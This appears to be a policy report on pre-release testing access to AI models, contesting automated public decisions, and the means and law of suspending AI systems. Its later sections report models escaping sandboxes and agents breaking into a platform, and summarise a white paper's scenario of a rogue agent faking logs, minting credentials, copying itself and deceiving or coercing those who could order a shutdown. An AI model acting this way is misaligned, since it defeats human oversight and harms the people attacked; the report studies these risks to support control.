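AISI had very good access to Anthropic's models in 2025. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that government researchers received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, internal security information and data about the filters. Anthropic changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found.

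The cooperation continued with the Mythos preview in April and May 2026. The documents are less clear about Mythos 5, which followed in June. The Financial Times later called Mythos 5.1 the first major model that a company had withheld from AISI before launch, which implies that the institute had tested Mythos 5 before its release.

The June directive required Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national", which on its face included British testers. If AISI lost access, the interruption was short, because it was running Mythos 5 in July. Ticong notes that AISI was allowed to test the model when the only other organisations with access were selected American ones.

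The clear break came on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. Its announcement said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office told Kelly that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release "only last week". But the Financial Times reported that British officials privately feared American AI companies were turning protectionist.

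An explanation emerged three weeks later, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them (relayed in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies," a senior official told Politico, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September.

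The official's statement is hard to reconcile with the case of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers finished early enough for AISI to test the model before its release. That is quite possible, since the policy only puts the United States first. But when a developer is in a hurry, the second tester can easily end up getting access after the public does.

The July incident might also have made Anthropic wary of AISI's facilities, but it probably was not the main reason. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that one outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic was evidently willing to let outsiders test the model despite such risks.

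On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). AISI's report of 2 December draws on what it calls "pre-deployment testing" and covers a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off. So AISI had regained early access to at least one of Anthropic's most capable models within about three months.

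### What voluntary access is worth

In 2025, Anthropic voluntarily gave AISI models at several stages of development, filter data and its own security information. A legal demand would probably not have produced this access as smoothly, because companies share more with testers who help them than with officials who might fine them.

Voluntary access is insecure because either the supplier or its home government can end it. Nothing Britain did to its law, its institute or its relations with Anthropic obviously explains the change in September. British officials seem to have had little to do except wait for Washington.

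How much missing the earlier tests matters depends on what the state wants to know. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the public with stricter safeguards. Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, a British agency could have tested how it summarised benefit claims, and missing the earlier tests would have made very little difference. But AISI could not have used Fable 5.1 to find out what the model can do in a cyberattack, because the safeguards block much of that work. AISI had also missed the weeks before launch, when a developer can still change the safeguards before anyone relies on them.

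Dependence on developers for access can also discourage criticism. By Pettit's test, an evaluator is dominated if it can't publish a damning report without worrying about access to the next model. AISI published its incident report on 4 August and was left without Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was retaliating, and in October it published its own critical analysis of the model's behaviour on the same day as AISI's. But a director who depends on invitations will notice the order of events and might hesitate over the wording of the next report.

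In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change went further, writing that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a network of foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The reversal in October makes this look too pessimistic about the short run, but the underlying concern remains because the same administration that withdrew the request could make it again.

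### Suppliers' reasons for caution

Some of suppliers' security concerns are justified, so a remedy that ignores them will fail. Hurel and colleagues developed their remedy through workshops and consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation bodies, governments and elsewhere. They list seven risks of letting outsiders test a model: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the test. Any of these could end with someone using the model as a weapon.

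They then set these risks against six kinds of access, from sending queries to reaching the developer's computing systems, and rate how serious each combination is. This is more useful than asking whether outside testing is "safe", because a tester who only sends queries cannot steal the weights and so does not need the precautions that protect them. For each risk they suggest technical, procedural or contractual controls, and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. Simple controls would include an account that expires on the last day of the test and a rule limiting each tester to the parts of the system needed for the task.

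The ratings are experts' judgements, and nobody yet has enough recorded incidents to check them. None of the seven headings obviously covers what happened at AISI in July, when the model itself attacked people outside the test. A thorough agreement between a supplier and an institute would also have to cover such attacks, for instance by specifying who monitors the model during a test and who may stop it.

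Hurel and colleagues want evaluators and developers to agree on common terms for access, adopt shared security standards, and revise both as they learn. Suppliers would then have fewer good reasons to refuse access. These measures would not have helped Britain much in September, when the stated reason for refusing access had nothing to do with AISI's security.

### Three ways to secure access

Parliament could turn voluntary access into a legal duty. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

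The main objection is that Britain is too small a market to enforce this. A developer could release its models late in Britain or not at all. A company whose home government forbids it to share a model would have to break one country's law or the other's. Developers might also become less forthcoming. RUSI reports that they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Even a big market does not guarantee access, as ENISA found. However, ENISA has none of the AI Office's powers, which had applied for only about a month when ENISA got Mythos 5.

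The best reply is to make the duty narrower. Britain could rule that no department may depend on a model for an essential service unless AISI has tested that version. A supplier that refused would lose only some public contracts. If Washington forbade the test, Britain would find out before its benefits offices had dismissed the staff who sort claims. A procurement rule would not cover dangerous models that the government never buys. Covering those would take a general law, which would mean more conflict with suppliers and their home governments.

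Allied institutes could also recognise one another's results. If five institutes can each test six models a year in depth, each state working alone has good evidence on six. If the institutes divide the work and spend a fifth of their effort repeating parts of one another's tests, all five states have good evidence on 24. This is a large gain when three major releases can come in one day.

A state that accepts another state's test results is still taking someone's word, even if it is no longer the supplier's. The testing institute may have had only a week, or may not be free to report everything it found, and its government may want its own companies to succeed. Repeating part of each test addresses much of this problem, provided that the institutes share their logs and methods as well as their conclusions. However, institutes cannot repeat a test without access to the model. If the United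 States asks its companies to withhold a model from foreigners, all the non-American members lose access together, and American testers may be unable to tell them anything.

Britain can offer testing in return. If Brundage is right about AISI's greater capacity, the United States would lose some useful testing by shutting it out. Such mutual need is a better safeguard than goodwill, and it gives Britain a reason to keep its institute strong even when access is poor.

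A third option is to let private auditors do most of the testing under public supervision. They already do a good deal of testing. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests, while 10a Labs sent the model over 6,700 prompts. A private firm in the supplier's own country may also get access to a model when a foreign government cannot.

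However, these firms were working under contract to Anthropic. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as AISI might if it feared losing its next invitation. Private evaluators also depend on voluntary access, as Apollo Research (2026), itself a private evaluator, makes clear. They are not necessarily safer hosts than a public institute, either. ITPro, where Kelly is an editor, traced incidents involving Meta's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to "misconfigurations" at Irregular, a private testing firm.

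A public supervisor could remove the worst of the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor for each model, paying it from a fee charged to all developers, and receiving the full logs at the same time as the developer. It could license only firms whose facilities it had inspected. It would also have to rerun a sample of the tests, because an auditor could cut corners for years if nobody repeated its work. It would therefore need staff who can run the tests and a copy of the model to run them on.

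## How people and officials contest a system's decisions

Claimants sometimes find faults that no evaluator would think to test for, because they know facts about their lives that are not in the file. Suppose the invented benefits office marks a claim as routine although the claimant has been in hospital for a month. *Contesting* that label means challenging it before someone who can order a correction. A state can also contest the terms on which a company supplies a system, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but this section covers challenges by the people a system affects and the officials who work with it.

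Contesting a decision has four requirements:

1. The person knows that the authority used a system, and for what.
2. The authority gives reasons that the person can answer. "Your claim did not meet our criteria" leaves nothing to say in reply, but a discharge letter can refute "We have no record of a hospital stay".
3. A reviewer who is free to disagree with the system looks at the case again, with enough time and with evidence other than the output.
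4. Somebody has the power to correct both the case and the system. Moving this claim to the urgent pile helps one claimant, while making the application fetch hospital records helps everyone in the same position.

An explanation meets only the requirement for reasons. The office could explain why it marked the claim routine and still leave the claim where it was. A complaint records a person's dissatisfaction, and an office can close it with an apology.

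Caseworkers who think a flag is wrong need much the same things as claimants. They can't contest a coloured label unless they are told which rule produced it, and moving one claim by hand doesn't change the rule.

### What challenges reveal

Lawyers usually defend appeals as an individual right. An authority also learns from appeals what its system is doing, so they are part of how it controls that system.

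Suppose the office's application looks up earlier records by surname. It misses the records of people who have changed their names, so the system marks four urgent claims a day as routine. Staff who re-sort 200 of the day's 4,000 claims by hand will come across one of these about once a week (4 × 200/4,000 = 0.2 a day). They will probably not notice the error, because they are reading the same incomplete file, and a bigger sample would not change that. A claimant who learns that the office found no earlier claims can see the mistake at once.

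Appeals are a poor substitute for an audit. Hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour, and people who are very ill or afraid of officials may not appeal at all. An office that relied on appeals alone might see few from the people least able to challenge its system and conclude that the system worked best for them.

### Horizon

Two older automated systems, Horizon and Robodebt, show what can happen when challenges have no effect. Horizon was accounting software and Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, so neither was modern AI.

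The British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran many of the branches, were responsible for the money. When a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss, though in many cases the software had created it. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted.

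The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) covers the human impact and redress. The inquiry found that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent. More than 10,000 people are seeking redress, and at least 13 deaths by suicide may be linked to the scandal (Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*). According to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people have been paid over £1.2 billion in redress.

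Sub-postmasters had notice that the figures came from Horizon, but they did not have reasons they could answer. They could see the size of a shortfall but could rarely trace the fault behind it, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. Simply denying that they had taken the money could not rebut accounts that everyone else believed.

The requirement for a free reviewer was not met either. The inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, found that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" throughout the life of the original version of Horizon. Newsio's *At least 13 people may have taken their own lives* (2025) reports that some employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that Horizon Online, which replaced that version, could also create illusory shortfalls. The courts were independent of the Post Office, but English law presumed that a computer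 had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the accused had little means of getting such evidence.

No one with power over Horizon corrected it in response to the challenges. People inside the Post Office had the crucial knowledge, but the Post Office still lacked command of the system because that knowledge did not stop the prosecutions. The matter reached the High Court only when 555 sub-postmasters brought a joint case. Hundreds of people with unexplained shortfalls suggest a software problem, even though any one of them alone would look like a thief or a bad bookkeeper.

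### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover benefits overpaid since the financial year 2010–11. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, APRA, describes how heavily the scheme relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed and on benefits. Averaging this income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have been earning while unemployed. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, they would seem to have been overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights they were on benefits. They would get a demand for A$5,200 even though they owed nothing.

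Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The later Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

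People who received a demand knew the government thought they owed money, but they could hardly answer it without showing what they had earned each fortnight. For someone who got a letter in 2016, that could mean finding payslips from 2010. Some recipients could not respond at all because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. For many people, the demands therefore did not meet the requirement for answerable reasons, because recipients in effect had to prove the government's estimate wrong.

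People who reached a tribunal had their cases heard by a reviewer who was free to disagree with the department. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, and that several oversight bodies looked into the scheme. But a ruling on one person's debt did not oblige the department to stop averaging other people's income, and it continued to do so despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero.

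So for about three years, people could get individual Robodebt decisions corrected, but the power, or at least the will, to correct the system was missing. A government that judged Robodebt by whether people could appeal would have found nothing badly wrong with it.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder to avoid this restriction by having a person sign off whatever the system recommends.

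SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in what the customer does. Otherwise nobody would owe OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not be making the decision and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. A public authority will usually rely on a law, which must include safeguards. At a minimum,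 the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

The same gap could easily arise in a benefits office, where the caseworker decides but only the integrator knows why the system flagged a claim. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) calls the ruling ground-breaking for AI-based decisions too. It is less certain that a label has a "significant" effect if it only changes a claim's place in the queue, though it probably does for a claimant who cannot pay the rent.

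The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information suggesting very good credit, the opposite of the result it had sent to the phone company.

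The Court ruled that people in CK's position have a right to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. It said the purpose of the explanation is to let people express a view and contest the decision.

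A benefits office could produce such an explanation by rerunning the claim with a hospital stay added. It would need the version of the model that made the original decision, which the supplier may have retired. The office could not rely on the model's own explanation, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on the label.

Suppliers cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake, and the Court of Justice found it incompatible with the GDPR. This compromise is sensible, but too slow for someone contesting a late benefit payment. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and CK was still trying to have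 that decision enforced when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision relies on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the authority using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions in which an official plays a real part, which the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not. However, Article 86 does not give the person a right to have the decision reviewed or corrected.

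Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed many of the Act's rules that summer, but not this article, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027. Because the Article 86 right depends on that classification, it may have little effect until then. For systems already in service, authorities could argue that the 2030 deadline applies. A claimant today would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

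| Requirement | Main source in EU law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | GDPR | Certain only for automated decisions |
| Answerable reasons | GDPR, and Article 86 of the AI Act | Disputes over secrets can take years |
| Free reviewer | GDPR | No set amount of time or evidence for the reviewer |
| Power to correct | GDPR | A general duty to reduce errors, but no route from one person's appeal to a repair of the system |

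### Whether officials disagree with the system

After SCHUFA, it matters legally whether the people who receive an automated score ever depart from it. The German court that referred the case found that banks refused a loan in "almost all cases" in which the score was too low. This finding is about lenders rather than officials, and it does not show why the lenders followed the score. They may have had good reasons to trust it, or they may not have thought about it.

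An office can find out which of these is happening with a small experiment. Suppose it takes 200 old claims for which it knows the right label, including 40 that the system got wrong. One group of caseworkers sorts them with the system's flag visible and a similar group sorts them without it. The results might look like this:

| Claims sorted correctly | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
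| System was right (160 claims) | 140 | 152 |
| System was wrong (40 claims) | 32 | 20 |
| All 200 claims | 172 | 172 |

In this invented result, the flag makes no difference to overall accuracy. But it leads caseworkers to miss 12 of the 40 errors they would have caught on their own, and anyone who appeals is likely to have a case among those 40. So a reviewer who sees the flag first is a weak safeguard for the people who need one. The office could ask reviewers to read the file and write down their own label before they see the system's. This takes longer, and an office that has cut its staff may not have the time.

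Caseworkers also have incentives to accept the flag. If they have to write a paragraph to overrule it but can accept it with one click, most will accept it. A caseworker who wrongly overrules the flag is easier to blame than one who wrongly follows it. An office that wants honest disagreement should make the two choices equally easy and judge caseworkers on whether their decisions were right rather than on how often they matched the system.

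### Could appeals overload the service?

Officials have good reason to fear easy appeals. If 1% of the office's 4,000 daily claimants appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, handling the appeals takes 20 hours, or about three people's working day. If 5% appeal, it takes 14 of the 20 remaining sorters. Triage is also hard because claimants lose nothing by asking to be treated as urgent. If everybody appeals, the queue goes back to what it was before, with more paperwork, and the people who gain will be those who are good at filling in forms.

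A clerk could deal with some of this by spending five minutes checking whether the claimant has pointed to a fact that the system lacked or misread, and sending only those cases for full review. This check also discourages appeals that only ask for faster treatment. It should not require legal language, or the office will screen claimants by their education rather than by whether they have pointed to such a fact.

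Many appeals may have one cause, which the office needs to examine only once. At half an hour each, reviewing 433,000 Robodebt cases would take one person more than 120 years. Yet they all raised the question of whether the government could base a debt on averaged income alone. If the department had answered it properly after the first tribunal defeats, most of the other cases need never have arisen. Correcting cases in bulk can clear valid debts, and some of the people whose debts Australia reduced to zero presumably did owe something. That seems a minor drawback compared with making each of them prove they owed nothing.

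To find common causes, the office has to record why each successful appeal succeeded and check whether any cause appears unusually often. Suppose it tracks 50 causes, and each normally accounts for two successful appeals a month. If these arise independently, a given cause has about a 5% chance of producing five or more in a month. An office that investigated every cause with at least five would have two or three false alarms a month and would soon stop taking them seriously. The chance of nine or more is about 1 in 4,200, so investigating only at nine or more would produce a false alarm roughly once in seven years. Nine successful appeals about missing hospital records in one month would therefore be a strong sign that something had changed, perhaps with an update.

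A threshold of nine is slow to catch a rare fault, so the office might use a lower one for errors that could leave somebody homeless. It should count only successful appeals, because a campaign group or a helpful website can produce hundreds of identical letters about a system that works well. It should also choose the threshold in advance, name the person who must investigate when appeals reach it, set a deadline, and require that person to publish the answer. Whether to stop the system in the meantime is a separate decision. In Australia, the department could have counted its tribunal defeats, but nobody with power over the scheme had to respond to the total.

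## Ways to suspend a system, and who has the power

Suppose the benefits office receives nine successful appeals about missing hospital records in one month, and an official needs three weeks to investigate. During that time, the office can leave its triage system running, restrict it or switch it off. *Suspension* means reversibly stopping or restricting the use of a deployed system while somebody reviews it. The mildest form is declining an update, and the most drastic is shutting a model down for all its users.

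### Six measures, from narrow to broad

| Measure | Who can carry it out | How fast | What else stops | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an update | The agency, if it holds the weights or has version pinning | At once | Security fixes and improvements in the update | Install the update after testing |
| Return to an earlier version | Whoever kept a working copy | Minutes to days | Everything gained since that version | Move forward again |
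| Bar one use | The agency or integrator, through settings; the supplier, through filters | Minutes to weeks | Little, if the software separates its functions | Restore the permission |
| Pause the agency's own use | The agency | Minutes | Every task the system did there | Reconnect it and clear the backlog |
| Withdraw it from a national market | The supplier, usually on a regulator's order | Days to months | Use by everyone else in the country | The regulator lifts the order |
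| Stop it at the source | The supplier, cloud company or data centre | Minutes if they are willing | Use in every country, perhaps other customers' services | Restart it, if the cause is gone |

The times are rough estimates for a hosted system. A narrow measure can take longer than a broad one. The office can pause everything within minutes by disabling the system's account, but removing only the priority flag might require the integrator to write and test new code. An official in a hurry will therefore be tempted to stop more than necessary. The office can avoid this by having the integrator build separate switches for the summary, the records search and the flag before the system goes live.

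An office that bars caseworkers from using an AI system's flag should also remove the flag from their screens. If the office merely tells them to ignore it, they will still see it, and it may still sway them.

An update is harder to refuse when it both changes the model's behaviour and closes a security hole. The office must then either keep a known weakness or accept an untested model, unless its contract requires the supplier to provide security fixes separately. Version pinning also works only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

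Going back to an earlier version leaves the faulty version's decisions in place. If a faulty update goes live on Monday morning and the office reverses it on Wednesday evening, the system sorts 12,000 claims in between. At the error rate of 1% used earlier, it marks 120 urgent claims as routine. The office can find them by comparing the two versions' answers on all 12,000 claims, as it would when testing an update, but only if it kept the inputs and the old version, including its instructions and filters.

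### An order has to reach someone who can carry it out

A minister can order an AI system stopped without having any means of stopping it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes three things that the phrase "kill switch" conflates. The *intervention level* is the part of the technology where someone acts, such as the chips, the network or the software. The *intervention owner* has technical control at that level and need not be the company that developed or owns the system. The *intervention action* is what the owner does, which can be narrow or broad. At the network level, for example, an owner might block one address or cut the connections between many. At the level of physical infrastructure, it might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

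Whoever issues the order therefore has to know where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can take that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In the benefits office, a faulty priority flag probably comes from the integrator's rule. If the minister orders the model's supplier to act, the supplier can stop the summaries in that office and perhaps in a dozen other agencies, but the integrator's application may keep attaching faulty flags.

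The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how easily a government can be wrong about who has the power to suspend an AI system. Officials feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company could not switch off a deployed copy. For the same reason, Anthropic could not have carried out an emergency order to stop one. That order would have had to go to the people running the Pentagon's own systems or its cloud.

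Feldgoise and colleagues also point out that different incidents require different ways of suspending a system. If a criminal uses a commercial model through an ordinary account, the supplier can block the account. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) has left its test environment without its operator noticing, someone has to find it first, and then several owners may have to act together to stop it.

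Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch, such as the "little gear" President Trump has imagined, can turn them off. AI companies are therefore building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI rebuilt its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and it wants those procedures to become fully automatic for severe problems. Automation removes the delay of finding somebody to decide, but a false alarm could then stop a public service before any official knows. A state that depends on such a supplier should ask what triggers a shutdown and whether its own services would stop too.

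### Cutting the electricity

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its power, which might seem to avoid the search for the right owner. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully, even if they already knew that the system had escaped its operator's control.

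The scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Meanwhile, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

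Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs, on which cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly:

1. The developer or the firm detects the problem. Here the false logs prevent that.
2. They disconnect the agent and revoke its passwords, but it has made new ones that nobody has listed.
3. The developer shuts down the model. In this case its licence gives it no control over the firm's copy or the machines.
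4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility. They have to reach many private parties, and one missed connection is enough to defeat the attempt.
6. The utility cuts the grid connection, but backup power keeps the machines running.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system would try to make the safeguards fail, by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown and by corrupting the computers that would carry it out. If four safeguards each failed one time in ten, all four would fail together one time in 10,000 if the failures were independent, but as often as one time in ten if a single cause could defeat them all.

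The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. Officials might be unable to find the machines, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it and could be done at many small sites. On-site power is a more certain obstacle, because it kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave, so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

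Cutting the grid connection is unnecessary if the operator cooperates, because it can switch off the machines itself. An operator that refuses can keep them running on its own backup generators. The sixth rung therefore adds little to the fourth unless officials can also enter the building or stop fuel deliveries.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. Their drafters didn't foresee that software inside one building could harm people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then a rogue AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

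A shutdown of this kind works only if officials can detect the agent, get the order and exhaust the backup power before the agent can move. If detection takes six hours, the order two days and exhausting the fuel another day, the shutdown takes 78 hours. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 37 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The agent would also need access to the weights and enough machines to run them, which is probably much harder than the copying, but it would have about three days to get both. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than officials can respond.

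The paper analyses an invented scenario under American law only, so it can't show how often any of this will happen. It is also a poor guide to the ordinary faults of public systems. The benefits office's triage system, for example, isn't hidden, and its operator will switch it off when asked. The paper's most useful point for other governments is that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

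### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act spreads the power to stop a system among its provider (the company that develops it), the body that uses it, national regulators and the European Commission.

| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Build a high-risk system so that a person can halt it safely, with a "stop" button or similar | 2 December 2027 |
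| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | User, such as a benefits office | Suspend use on finding reason to think the system presents a risk, and tell the provider and the regulator | 2 December 2027 |
| 79 | National regulator | Order correction, withdrawal or recall; restrict the system if the company fails to act | 2 August 2026 |
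| 93 | European Commission | Ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 2 August 2026 |

The deadlines were postponed to 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 for their existing systems. An office that bought its triage system this year may therefore go almost four years without a duty under Article 26 to suspend it, though the Act doesn't stop it from suspending the system voluntarily.

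Article 26 places the duty to suspend on the body that can act fastest. An office needs only a reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, not proof that the system caused harm. A run of successful appeals about hospital records could well be such a reason.

Article 79 is slower because the regulator must first evaluate the system, then give the company at most 15 working days to correct the problem, before it can impose its own ban or restriction. Other member states and the Commission normally have three months to object. For now, the regulator can also enforce little against a benefits system except the Act's outright prohibitions.

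Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one risks the same fine as a provider that refuses to let the AI Office examine its model. The Commission can request mitigation or withdrawal because of a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It may also talk to the provider first and accept binding commitments instead. This procedure is sensible for a model that thousands of organisations use, but it isn't suited to stopping one in an emergency.

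### Orders that stopped a system

European authorities used privacy and human rights law to stop AI and similar systems before the AI Act existed. A Dutch law on *SyRI* (System Risk Indication) allowed agencies to combine data on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to flag people for fraud investigations. Civil society groups sued the state in 2018. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that disclosure would let people adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

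On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled, in *NJCM and others v. the Netherlands*, that the law behind the fraud-detection system SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to verify that the intrusion was justified. It declared the provisions behind SyRI not binding. The government stopped using the system and did not appeal, so the stop was permanent.

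The case took almost two years, and SyRI remained available throughout. The ruling was easy to carry out, because the state ran SyRI itself and no one's payments depended on it. Only parliament could have restored the system, by passing a law with better safeguards.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 it used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, and did not check users' ages. The Garante could not switch ChatGPT off itself, but OpenAI blocked access from Italy within about a day. The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order, including clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI restored the service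 on 28 April.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. This suggests that many people got back to work by evading the ban rather than by doing without ChatGPT. A ministry couldn't lawfully evade a ban, so the two-day drop probably understates the effect on a public office that depends on a banned system.

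In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect and no end date. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked at first. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, and no order could recall the copies people had downloaded.

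OpenAI accepted the Garante's authority and wanted its Italian customers back, so the regulator could stop the service and negotiate its return. It could do neither with DeepSeek, and a state should expect the same difficulty with any supplier that has no staff, assets or significant revenue in the country.

### What American law provides

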